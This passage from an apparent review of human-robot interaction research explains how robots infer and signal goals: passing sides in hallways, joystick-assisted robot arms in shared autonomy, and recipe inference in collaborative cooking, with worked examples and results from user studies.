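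An oncoming pedestrian can see the robot approaching but needs to know on which side it will pass. A designer can represent this by replacing the robot's destination with two possible goals, half a metre to either side of the far end. A straight path keeps the probability of each goal at 0.5, so the robot has to move sideways to show which side it will take. *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith, 2023) makes a similar change by redefining legibility and predictability for goals that move, such as a passing side.

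### Committing to a side early

*Social Momentum* (2018), by Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper, describes a planner that represents passing sides directly, using angular momentum, a physical measure of how strongly things turn about a point. Two walkers who both keep right turn anticlockwise, seen from above, about the point midway between them. If both keep left, they turn clockwise, and if they walk straight at each other, the angular momentum is zero. Its sign therefore indicates the passing side, and its size indicates how clearly the two have settled on that side. The planner estimates which side the other person already favours and chooses a movement that increases the angular momentum in the matching direction. With several people, it combines the estimates for all of them.

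If neither walker favours a side, there is nothing to reinforce. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, designed a controller for exactly this case. It keeps a number z, which they call the robot's opinion. A positive z means left, a negative z means right, and zero means straight on. The number changes over time according to

dz/dt = −d·z + u·tanh(α·z + γ·h + b)

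The term −d·z pulls the opinion back to zero. The tanh term pushes it away from zero but levels off, which limits the push. Inside the tanh, h measures which way the person is heading, b is any built-in preference of the robot, and α and γ are weights. The factor u, which Cathcart and colleagues call attention, rises as the person gets closer.

Suppose the person walks straight at the robot and the robot has no preference, so h and b are both zero. For small z, tanh(α·z) is about α·z, and the equation becomes dz/dt ≈ (α·u − d)·z. If u is below d/α, any slight lean dies away and the robot keeps going straight. If u is above d/α, even a slight lean grows until the robot is firmly committed to one side, which side being random. In one experiment, d and α were equal, so the critical value of u was 1. The attention formula gives this value when a person walking straight at the robot is about 6.3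 metres away. The controller needs only the person's position and heading, not a forecast of their path.

Cathcart and colleagues ran 90 head-on trials in which they told the person to go straight, bear left or bear right, and gave the robot a preference for left, for right or for neither. The robot without a preference always picked a side, and when the person walked straight at it, it went left about as often as right. When its preference clashed with the person's choice, it started towards its own side and then switched. It came closest to people who ignored it. In half of the trials the robot could turn up to 45° away from its goal, and in the other half only 30°. The smaller angle shortened the path but usually brought the robot closer to the person. The robot is mathematically guaranteed to pick a side, but Cathcart and colleagues expect that if the angle is too small, it could no longer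 avoid a collision.

### Five ways of approaching 45 people

Goyal and colleagues compared passing-side and destination signals in a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, built from room dividers. In each of five trials, a participant crossed the hallway six times to put stickers on easels at the two ends, while a wheeled robot crossed in the opposite direction. The participant set off when a gong sounded, so that the two always met head-on.

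All five strategies ran on a model predictive controller. Twenty times a second, it simulated 250 possible movements over the next three seconds, scored them, and began the one that scored best. The score combined safety and progress with a reward for legibility that was weighted towards the earliest moments. The controller predicted the person's movement separately by assuming they would keep their current velocity, which is workable with only one person in the hallway.

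One strategy signalled the destination. Another signalled a passing side that the researchers assigned at random and kept fixed during the encounter. A third, adaptive version chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take. The fourth was Social Momentum, and the fifth had no reward for legibility.

Goyal and colleagues measured people's average acceleration, since repeatedly speeding up and slowing down makes an encounter less smooth. They later added two exploratory measures. Conflict-resolution time is how long before their closest point the person and robot were already on course to pass with their centres at least 0.8 metres apart. The robot's share of the avoidance is the fraction of the reduction in conflict that came from its changes in velocity. Participants rated competence and discomfort from 1 to 9.

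| Strategy | Conflict-resolution time (seconds) | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 | 0.23 | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 | 0.19 | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 | 0.18 | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility | 0.28 | 0.14 | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 0.09 | 4.62 | 3.09 |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing. People accelerated significantly less with any of the three passing-side strategies than with either of these. They also found the destination strategy more mentally and physically demanding than Social Momentum or the adaptive passing-side strategy, and one complained that the robot "took the same path I was moving". The reward for conveying the destination favours driving straight ahead, so it probably made the robot less likely to move aside. That would explain why the robot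 did the smallest share of the avoiding under this strategy.

People walked about as smoothly with the fixed-side strategy as with the adaptive ones, but rated it as less competent, and no better than the robot without legibility. They evidently minded that the robot ignored their own choice of side. The strategies did not differ significantly in how much people's paths twisted or in how strongly people agreed with the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". The statement's wording may partly explain the similar agreement, because in a hallway with two ends, the robot's destination is obvious under every strategy.

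It is harder to tell whether people understood the signals or simply had more room. A robot that moves aside early lengthens the conflict-resolution time even if the person ignores it, and Social Momentum made the widest and earliest sideways movements. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are difficult to separate. They did find evidence against a simpler explanation, that the better strategies just followed the local custom of passing on a particular side, as 69% of all encounters did. The fixed-side robot, whose side was chosen at random, followed that custom only about half the time but still did better on the objective measures than the destination strategy, which followed it in 81% of encounters.

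### Distracted pedestrians

Many pedestrians are looking at a phone. Goyal and colleagues represent this with a parameter λ for inattention, in a model of what the person infers:

P(intent | movement so far) ∝ exp(−cost / λ)

This is the noisily rational model with 1/λ in place of β. Suppose the robot in the 5-metre hallway has moved 1 metre forward and half a metre to the right. The point on the right is then 4.00 metres away and the point on the left is 4.12 metres away. The probability that the robot will pass on the right is 0.77 for an attentive person with λ = 0.1 and 0.53 for a distracted one with λ = 1. No swerve could raise the distracted person's figure above 0.73, because the two points are only a metre apart.

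In the second study, 45 new participants did the sticker task while they listened to a recorded passage and answered questions about it on a phone. Goyal and colleagues tested Social Momentum, the adaptive side and the controller without legibility, and reused the first study's results for undistracted people. The recording distracted participants, who rated the mental demand at 8.6 out of 21, compared with 4.1 without it, and walked at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11.

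Distracted people rated all three strategies about the same, but moved differently depending on which one the robot used. Conflict-resolution time was 2.35 seconds with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive side and 0.81 without legibility, and all the differences were significant. The robot's share of the avoidance was 0.24, 0.23 and 0.20, in the same order. People accelerated less with both legible strategies than without legibility, but only the difference between Social Momentum and no legibility was significant. Goyal and colleagues had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence for that.

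The researchers suggest that distracted people may respond to the robot's motion at the edge of their vision without thinking about what it intends. The extra room is an equally good explanation, since it would help even someone who inferred nothing. The study also does not test the formula for λ, because the researchers varied how distracted people were but not the value of λ in the robot's controller. In future work, they plan to have the robot estimate λ during an encounter and swerve further for someone on the phone.

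In both studies the robot moved at no more than 0.33 metres per second, the manufacturer's recommended limit and less than a third of the participants' normal walking speed. It planned three seconds ahead, in which it could cover only a metre, so a person who misread it had plenty of time to walk round it. Goyal and colleagues think the low speed also let people concentrate on the recording without fear of a collision. Identical, timed encounters allow a fair comparison between strategies, and the advantage of passing side over destination is convincing under these conditions. But participants in the first study met the robot about 30 times, while a traveller in a station may meet it once, among other people who need to pass it on different sides. A faster robot would also leave less time to correct a mistake. Goyal and colleagues are now moving their system into a university building, where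 it will meet people who are not following a script.

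## Inferring a user's goal when a person and a robot steer one arm

In shared autonomy, a person's commands and the robot's assistance control the same machine, unlike in the hallway, where the person and the robot each controlled their own movement. A typical user has a motor impairment and uses a joystick to guide a robot arm, which may be mounted on a wheelchair. The arm's hand can move along three axes and rotate about three, but a joystick has only two or three axes, so fetching a cup without help is slow and tedious. The robot can take over much of this work if it can guess which object the user wants.

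### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, divided assistance into prediction and arbitration. The robot predicts the goal from the user's commands and works out how it would move to that goal by itself. It then arbitrates between its own command and the user's, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average:

command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

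The user steers alone when α = 0, and the robot steers alone when α = 1. Suppose the user pushes the stick straight ahead, but the object the robot guesses the user wants is 40° to the right. If α = 0.5 and both command the same speed, the hand moves 20° to the right of straight ahead.

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should rise with the robot's confidence in its prediction. A timid robot helps only when its confidence is very high, while an aggressive one uses a large α even when its confidence is low. According to *Assistive Teleoperation*, earlier studies had given mixed results on how much autonomy users like. A user study in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) suggested that the right α also depends on the situation and the user.

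Blending works poorly on a crowded table. If several objects lie in roughly the same direction, the robot can't be confident which one the user wants until the hand is close, so a robot that waits for confidence helps late.

### Helping before the goal is clear

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) let the robot help towards all the possible goals at once. They treat the task as a POMDP in which only the user's goal is hidden. The robot treats each joystick command as an observation and updates its estimate of the goal by Bayes' rule, using a noisily rational model of the user.

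The robot must update its estimate of the user's goal using only the user's commands. Many earlier predictors used where the hand started and where it was now, which causes no problem if only the user has moved the hand. But if the robot has been pulling the hand towards a cup, such a predictor counts the robot's pull as evidence that the user wants the cup. The robot then pulls harder, which further increases its confidence.

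Solving this POMDP exactly would take too long, so Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimisation. For each goal g, the robot calculates Q_g(action), the total cost of taking an action now and then doing the best thing for that goal. It averages these costs, weighting each by the probability of the goal:

Q(action) = Σ P(g) × Q_g(action)

The robot favours the action with the lowest average cost. This helps early on, for example when the hand is at (0, 0), a cup is at (−1, 4), a can is at (1, 4), and the cost is the distance remaining after a step of length 1.

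| Step | Distance left to cup | Distance left to can | Average if both are equally likely | Average if the can has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| Straight ahead | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Towards the can | 3.27 | 3.12 | 3.20 | 3.14 |

When both objects are equally likely to be the user's goal, the robot moves straight ahead, because that helps with either one. Once the probability that the user wants the can reaches 0.9, turning towards it becomes slightly better than going straight. If the hand were halfway between the two objects, any step towards one would move it away from the other, so the robot could not usefully help until the user showed a preference.

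The real system also adds a penalty for departing from the user's command. It computes each Q_g as if the user will now let go and the robot will finish the task alone, which makes the calculation quick and less sensitive to mistakes in the model of the user. An object can have many acceptable grasps (16 for a ball in one example), and the robot plans for the one easiest to reach from the hand's current position.

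Each Q_g assumes that the robot will know the goal from the next step on, so a robot using hindsight optimisation never acts merely to gain information. It could, for instance, learn something by drifting towards the cup to see whether the user objects, but the calculation assigns no value to that information because it assumes the robot is about to know the goal anyway. Javdani and colleagues think this suits shared autonomy, since the user already provides information by steering all the time, and a robot that kept testing the user would probably be frustrating.

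A study of 10 people, all with experience in robotics, compared hindsight optimisation with blending. Each participant used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each system. The blending system based its confidence on the distance to the nearest target, so it gave no help at the start, whereas hindsight optimisation helped immediately. Participants finished faster with hindsight optimisation (p = .006) and moved the joysticks less (p = .021).

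But participants did not like hindsight optimisation better. When asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.9 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation) with 4 as neutral, the average was 2.9. Both results favoured blending, but neither was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 10 people. Participants knew they had been quicker with hindsight optimisation, but they felt less in control, and one disliked the sense that the robot had a mind of its own.

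The recorded movements suggest why opinions differed. Some people who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. The model accounts for neither habit, because it assumes that users steer as if nobody were helping. Later models include a user's adaptability, which is the probability that the user switches to the robot's way after a disagreement.

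### When the user knows that the robot is learning

A user who realises that the robot is guessing their goal can also steer in a way that makes the goal clearer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over it. If the human wants coffee, the robot is rewarded when the human gets coffee, not when the robot gets coffee itself. The paper offered the game as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting an autonomous system to pursue what people want.

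Ordinary goal inference assumes that the human acts as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there. In an assistance game, acting this way may be a mistake for the human, as an example with office supplies shows. A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

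Let θ be 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1.00, so an efficient human makes two staples. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the human values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. Making one of each is better whenever 1 + 50 exceeds both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ. This holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an efficient human would make one of each only at exactly 0.5.

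In this game, the human has a reason to teach without being told to, because a better-informed robot increases the reward they share. For the same reason, the robot can benefit from asking a question or waiting for another command when what it expects to learn outweighs the delay. Hindsight optimisation leaves out this reason to gather information.

An assistance game is easier to solve than most games with hidden information because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a POMDP, and that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the state of the world and the robot's current estimate of θ. Computing such a pair is still hard, though researchers have since applied the idea to tasks as large as building in Minecraft. A more basic difficulty is that the two players would have to agree on their strategies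 beforehand, and an engineer can program only the robot.

### Reading between the lines

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly coordinated human with a noisily rational one:

P(human's action | θ, robot's estimate) ∝ exp(β · Q(action, robot's estimate; θ))

Here Q is the reward the team can expect after the action, so higher is better. It depends partly on what the robot will conclude from the action. The human is therefore pedagogic, meaning she favours informative actions when they help the task. The robot is pragmatic, meaning it interprets each action as chosen by someone who knows the robot is watching.

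The definition is circular because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions the human finds valuable. Fisac and colleagues look for action values and interpretations that are consistent with each other, called a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, and compute them backwards from the end of the task. This stops the regress of beliefs about beliefs, assuming the human can roughly infer the robot's current beliefs from its behaviour.

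A robot can learn more from a joystick push if it assumes the person knows it is guessing their goal. Suppose a can is straight ahead and a cup is ahead and to the right. Someone who wants the can always pushes forward. Someone who wants the cup and isn't thinking about the robot pushes forward half the time and right half the time. If both objects were equally likely at first, a forward push raises the probability of the can to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. Now suppose someone who wants the cup knows the robot is guessing, and so pushes right 90% of the time and forward only 10%. A forward push then raises the probability of the can to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, because someone who wanted the cup would probably have pushed right.

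In a simulated kitchen built by Fisac and colleagues, a human wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. At her second turn, she waits. A robot that assumes she is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe doesn't correct its mistake. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added spinach at that point to make this clear, so it switches to soup.

With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for ordinary inference. With a much more erratic human (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. These results are calculated for simulated humans who behave just as the robot assumes, so they don't cover a pragmatic robot working with someone who isn't trying to signal anything. In the joystick example, that robot would be 91% sure that the can was the goal when the evidence justified only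 67%.

There may also be more than one equilibrium. If a human can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, pressing red for the red object works, but so does pressing red for the blue one, provided both players expect it. This is the hallway problem again. People would immediately see that the colors should match, but a robot might not.

### Showing the user what the robot has inferred

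The user also needs to be able to tell which object the robot is helping them reach. When two objects stand close together, an efficient movement towards one looks much like a movement towards the other, so the user can't tell whether the robot has inferred the right goal. They keep steering unnecessarily if it has, and find out late if it hasn't.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* applies legible motion to this problem. Its planner can't optimise a whole path in advance, as the planner for the two cups did, because the user may do something unexpected at any moment. It therefore scores single actions, 30 times a second. For the goal θ* that the robot thinks most likely, the legibility of a robot action a is

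L(a) = log P(a | θ*) − log max P(a | θ), with the maximum taken over all the other goals

P is the noisily rational model of the user, which the robot here applies to its own action. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It is high if a person heading for θ* would be much more likely to make this movement than a person heading for the goal most easily confused with θ*, and zero if both would be equally likely to. The robot considers a range of directions around the direct one and chooses the action that maximises λL plus a term that rewards getting close to the goal. With λ = 0, it takes the direct route.

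In the earlier example, the cup is at (−1, 4) and the can is at (1, 4). Suppose the robot is convinced that the user wants the can, and β is 1. Per unit of movement, a small step straight towards the can gets 1.00 closer to the can and 0.88 closer to the cup, so L is 0.12. A step at 45° to the right gets 0.86 closer to the can and 0.51 closer to the cup, so L is 0.34. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.12 for the direct step and 1.20 for the slanting one, so the robot prefers the slanting step.

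How hard the robot pushes depends on an adaptive authority rule. In both of the paper's studies, the user's share of the command was

user's share = 0.6 − 0.4 × confidence factor × nearness factor

The confidence factor is 0 until the probability of θ* reaches 0.6 and then rises steadily to 1. The nearness factor is 0 when the hand is far from the goal and rises to 1 as it approaches. If θ* has a probability of 0.9 and the hand is halfway through the zone in which nearness counts, the factors are 0.75 and 0.5 and the user's share is 0.45. The robot supplies 40% of the command even at the baseline, which the paper describes as full user control. The user can hand the whole task to the robot by letting go of the stick.

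In the simulation study, 20 people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two goals that were close together. Each participant completed 15 trials. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked the participant whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
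| Named the goal the robot had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness (1 to 10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration (1 to 10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without legibility, people did little better than a coin toss at naming the goal the robot had inferred. The moderate setting worked nearly as well as the strong one, which some participants found too assertive. People also moved the stick significantly less with either legible setting.

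In the arm study, 15 people guided a real arm to one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, with λ at 0 or 1. Legible help raised the average rating for intuitiveness from 5.08 to 8.25 and for collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. Control effort fell by 27%. The reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9 because the arm no longer took the shortest route. For safety reasons, the researchers did not stop the arm to ask questions, so only the simulation directly measured what people understood.

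The two ratings in the arm study were very strongly correlated (r = .93). The paper concludes from this that understanding the robot is the main cause of good collaboration. But people gave both ratings together after each trial, and may have rated both higher just because they liked the run, much as people in the tea experiment rated an easy movement as predictable. The drop in effort is better evidence because it shows that people steered less.

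### Keeping a sense of control

The preference of those participants in 2015 who chose the slower system fits a general dilemma described in a review, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025). Giving the robot too little autonomy leaves the user with a heavy workload, while giving it too much erodes the user's sense of control.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) measured users' sense of agency, meaning how far they felt they were causing the arm's movement. Their 24 participants grasped a can while the robot blended in its own command with a weight α, between 0 and 1, that they did not know. Participants reported less agency as α rose. The robot knew the goal throughout, so wrong guesses can't explain the loss. The hand's path tended to be shorter when the sense of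 agency was weaker (r = .52 between agency and path length), but in some trials with a high α, participants rated their agency above neutral and the path was still close to the shortest.

In another part of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial. They left it at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials, set it near full autonomy in 20% and steered entirely alone in 5%. The 54% figure is weak evidence that people want an even split, because the dial started at 0.5 and turning it while steering was extra work. In two-thirds of trials, participants didn't touch the dial after the arm started moving.

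Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could monitor the angle between the movement the user commands and the movement the arm makes, which was 20° in the earlier blending example. Ratings were lower when the angle was larger. Because the robot can compute the angle at every moment, it could reduce its assistance before the user feels overruled. This may conflict with legible assistance, which deliberately leaves the direct route and so could widen the angle, although legible assistance also gives the user a reason to give up control.

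Collier and colleagues point out that their findings may not carry over to disabled users, who may experience agency differently. But they cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries made less effort with full autonomy but were on average more satisfied with manual control.

### Objects outside the robot's list

All these methods start from a list of goals. If the user wants a napkin and the list contains only the cup and the can, the robot may still become confident about whichever lies nearer to the napkin. It then pulls the hand away from what the user wants, with growing authority. *Legible Shared Autonomy* did not test cases where the robot is confident about the wrong goal, and it acknowledges that its system could make such a mistake harder to ignore. The user would at least see the mistake sooner, but would have to fight a stronger pull to correct it.

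In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) had the robot check whether any goal on its list explains the user's commands well. If none does, the robot gives back control, watches the user complete the task without its help the first time, and adds the new goal to its list.

*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a system for tabletop tasks that doesn't need a list of possible goals. It uses computer vision to find what the user might be reaching for, without earlier demonstrations. In the paper's comparisons, a standard method that relies on such a list failed and frustrated users when the list was wrong or missing.

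A robot that has found a cup may still not know whether the user wants to drink from it or move it out of the way. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) therefore makes the list of possible goals part of what the robot infers. It uses a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of guesses, favours those that fit the observations and replaces the others. Each guess is a meaningful goal, and the set changes as the user steers. The system also writes the code for its assistance as it goes, because nobody has programmed the robot to help with a goal that has just appeared.

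## Inferring a cooking partner's recipe when it is hidden or changes

Every push of a joystick provides a little evidence of where the user wants to go, but a person preparing a meal may reveal almost nothing about the dish for many steps, because an action like fetching a tomato fits dozens of dishes. A robot sharing the kitchen has to do something useful during those steps, and if it assumes the wrong dish, much of its work is wasted.

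### Recipes that begin alike

Suppose a stew and a salad both begin with fetching a tomato, an onion and a cucumber, in any order. The vegetables then go into a pan for the stew or a bowl for the salad. The robot at first gives each dish a probability of 0.5. A cook is equally likely to fetch each vegetable for either dish, so Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same number, and the estimate is still 0.5 after all three steps. If cooks reach for the right container 90% of the time, seeing the cook reach for the pan raises the probability of stew to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9.

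The robot's own moves affect how soon that fourth step comes. Suppose the robot and the person take turns, with the robot going first. If the robot guesses that the dish is stew, it might turn on the stove, fill the pan with water, and fetch a carrot and some broccoli. The person fetches the three shared vegetables and reaches for a container only on their fourth turn. If they reach for the bowl, all four of the robot's moves were useless. The robot could instead fetch the onion and the cucumber, which are useful for either dish. The person would then have only the tomato left to fetch and would have to choose a container on their second turn.

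### Dividing up a known recipe

Even when both partners know the recipe, each still has to work out which part the other is doing. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, developed a method for this called Bayesian Delegation and tested it in simulated kitchens modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. With two cooks and two sub-tasks, such as chopping the tomato and chopping the lettuce, there are four possible allocations, two of which put both cooks on the same sub-task. Each cook estimates the allocation from what everyone has done so far:

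P(allocation | actions so far) ∝ P(allocation) × P(actions so far | allocation)

The last term comes from applying the noisily rational model to each cook and the sub-task the allocation gives it. The prior favours sub-tasks that are quick to finish. The cook acts on the most probable allocation. If that allocation puts both cooks on one sub-task, the cook plans as though it controlled both of them and carries out its own half. This lets two cooks on opposite sides of a counter pass food across without having agreed to.

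Pairs of these cooks finished in 35.3 steps on average over nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. Cooks that kept the prior but never updated it took 37.6 steps, and cooks that updated from a uniform prior took 50.4. With two cooks, starting from a sensible guess about who would do what saved more steps than updating that guess by watching the partner. Watching helped more in teams of three, which took 34.5 steps with the full method, 41.3 without updating and 56.8 with a uniform prior. When Wang and colleagues paired each type of cook with the other types, the full method's advantage over the version with a uniform prior shrank to half a step (48.3 against 48.8).

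The 45 people in the study watched six scenes rather than cooking with the agents themselves, and judged which sub-task each cook was doing. The full method matched their judgements better than any of the alternatives did.

### Making the goal show itself

A person could help the robot infer the recipe by starting with the step that reveals the most about it, but people may not think to do this. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which people working in a team did not choose actions that made their goal clear. The robot can instead act so that the person's next ordinary step is informative, as it did by fetching the onion and the cucumber.

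Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call the moment when the cook has to choose between pan and bowl a Critical Decision Point. For every goal, the robot has a bank of action sequences that would achieve it, and from these it computes how likely each next action is. It then adds up how much the goals disagree:

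disagreement = Σ D(P(next action | goal i), P(next action | goal j)), over all pairs of goals

D is a distance between two probability distributions, for example half the sum of the absolute differences. In the stew and salad example, the disagreement is 0 while only shared steps are possible and 0.8 when the cook reaches for a container. A situation is a Critical Decision Point if its disagreement exceeds a chosen threshold.

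In the kitchen, the robot looks four moves ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each move. It favours sequences that are useful for many recipes and sequences that should change its estimate of the goal a lot. It makes the first move of the best sequence, watches how the person responds, and then plans again.

Ghose and colleagues compared this approach with three alternatives. The first, information-gain maximisation, looks for actions that should reduce the robot's uncertainty the most. Researchers first used it for cars that probe other drivers, and the version here also rewarded steps towards the most likely dish. The second used Critical Decision Points but ignored everything done earlier in the task. The third was Bayesian Delegation, adapted to infer a dish and to take turns.

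The simulated cook prepared each of 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average if the robot made no mistakes. The researchers also ran each method on a real robot arm for two recipes, with one researcher as the cook. The table shows how many extra steps each method needed.

| Method | Simulation (average) | Kale tomato smoothie | Nut chocolate parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Decision Points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
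| Information-gain maximisation | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical Decision Points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation (adapted) | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

Looking for Critical Decision Points is not enough by itself, since the version without history did worse in simulation than information-gain maximisation. On the real arm, the version without history fetched both a glass and a mixing spoon, which no listed recipe uses together. Information-gain maximisation committed too early and fetched an onion for the smoothie.

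The full method also needed both parts of its score. A robot that scored only general usefulness predicted the dish well but kept putting off the specific steps the dish needed. One that scored only changes to its estimate wasted fewer steps but predicted poorly.

The result for Bayesian Delegation is weak evidence about the original method, which was built for cooks who know the recipe and work at the same time. The simulated cook was also easy to predict because it never made a mistake or changed its mind, and the robot's goal predictor had trained on 300,000 action sequences for the same 30 recipes.

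The evidence from real people for goal inference is better in simpler tasks. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) reports a behavioural experiment in which a robot predicted its partner's next goal from their movement and replanned as it went. Teams did significantly better with this robot than with one that did not adapt, and participants preferred it. But inferring someone's next goal from their movement is much easier than inferring a dish that is 15 steps away.

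### A partner who hides the goal

Ghose and colleagues also tried Critical Decision Points in hide-and-seek, where the person does not want to be understood and the robot sees them only occasionally. The person follows one of several routes to a hiding place. Because the map is small, the robot can work out in advance where those routes split.

A seeker that only chases the hider learns little, because the hider makes the same escape manoeuvre whenever it sees the seeker. In the new method, the seeker shows itself just long enough to drive the hider towards a place where the routes diverge, then moves out of sight. When the hider returns to its route, it reveals which one it is following.

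In four simulated environments, this method caught the hider sooner than chasing or random exploration did. With real wheeled robots it took 27 time steps on average, while chasing took 24 more and random exploration 39 more. The idea therefore works in competition, without a helpful partner or an unbroken view, but it needs a hider who moves as the seeker expects. The simulated hiders always used the same escape manoeuvre, and in the laboratory a researcher steered the hider along a route the seeker already had in its bank. A hider who suspected the seeker's method could take a false turn to mislead it.

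### When the cook changes their mind

All of this assumes that the cook sticks to one dish. If someone gives up on a smoothie halfway and makes a parfait instead, some of their earlier steps become misleading evidence, but the berries may go into the parfait too.

In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), the robot keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each of which might contain the actions still relevant to the person's goal. It adds each new action to every subset and checks whether any recipe could include all the actions in that subset. If no subset fits any recipe, the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It then reviews the person's whole history and drops actions, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until the remaining actions and the newest one fit some recipe.

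In a trial with a real robot arm, the cook (again one of the researchers) started making a berry smoothie. After someone had fetched the berries and switched on the blender, the robot fetched yogurt and a glass. The cook then put the yogurt into the glass instead of the blender. The robot recognised that the recipe had changed and helped make a fruit parfait.

The robot chooses its own action by counting how many of the plausible recipes each action would help. Suppose a berry smoothie, a fruit parfait and fruit oatmeal are all still possible. Fetching berries scores 3, fetching yogurt scores 2 and switching on the blender scores 1. The robot fetches the berries and leaves the blender to the person. If the person uses it, the robot can infer that the recipe is the smoothie. When several subsets of past actions are plausible, the robot plans for each and adds up the scores.

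In simulation, a cook switched once between two of the 30 recipes, which gives 870 ordered pairs. The main baseline was a recursive Bayesian method, which also allows for changing goals but relies on a short history and needs the person to take a revealing action. When the goal stayed fixed, both methods generally stopped misidentifying the recipe about halfway through. When it changed, the new method identified the new recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps, even when the cook made mistakes on 10% of steps. In the parfait trial, the recursive Bayesian method identified the new recipe only at the last step.

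The robot can't detect a change of recipe as long as everything the person has done still fits some recipe. This often does little harm, because the earlier steps are then useful for the new dish too. Mistakes are harder to handle, because one wrong ingredient can look just like a change of recipe. The method also needs a complete list of recipes and strict turn-taking, and neither partner may wait or repeat an action.

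### Goals that nobody has listed

With a language model, the robot doesn't need the list of dishes, because the model can suggest ones that nobody programmed in. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a system that combines what a person says with what they do. If the person asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and then fetches oats and fruit, a language model proposes dishes such as fruit oatmeal and fruit parfait. A second model scores how well each possible action suits each dish and each stated preference. The robot plans a few actions ahead and picks the sequence with the highest total score.

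The researchers tested BALI in 967 simulated runs, each with a pair of preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast".

| Method | Extra steps | Likeliest dish was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only (an earlier method called GOOD) | 13.4 | 57% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
| Large language model choosing each action | 11.4 | 45% |
| BALI, no questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75% |
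| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 79% |

When BALI asked no questions, its top guess was right hardly more often than GOOD's, but it wasted only about a third as many steps. Most of that reduction probably came from choosing actions that suited several likely dishes. Asking about two questions per meal then improved the guesses themselves. The robot still does worse without a list of recipes. When Ghose and colleagues gave it all 30 recipes and many ways of making each, it wasted 0.12 steps without questions and none with them.

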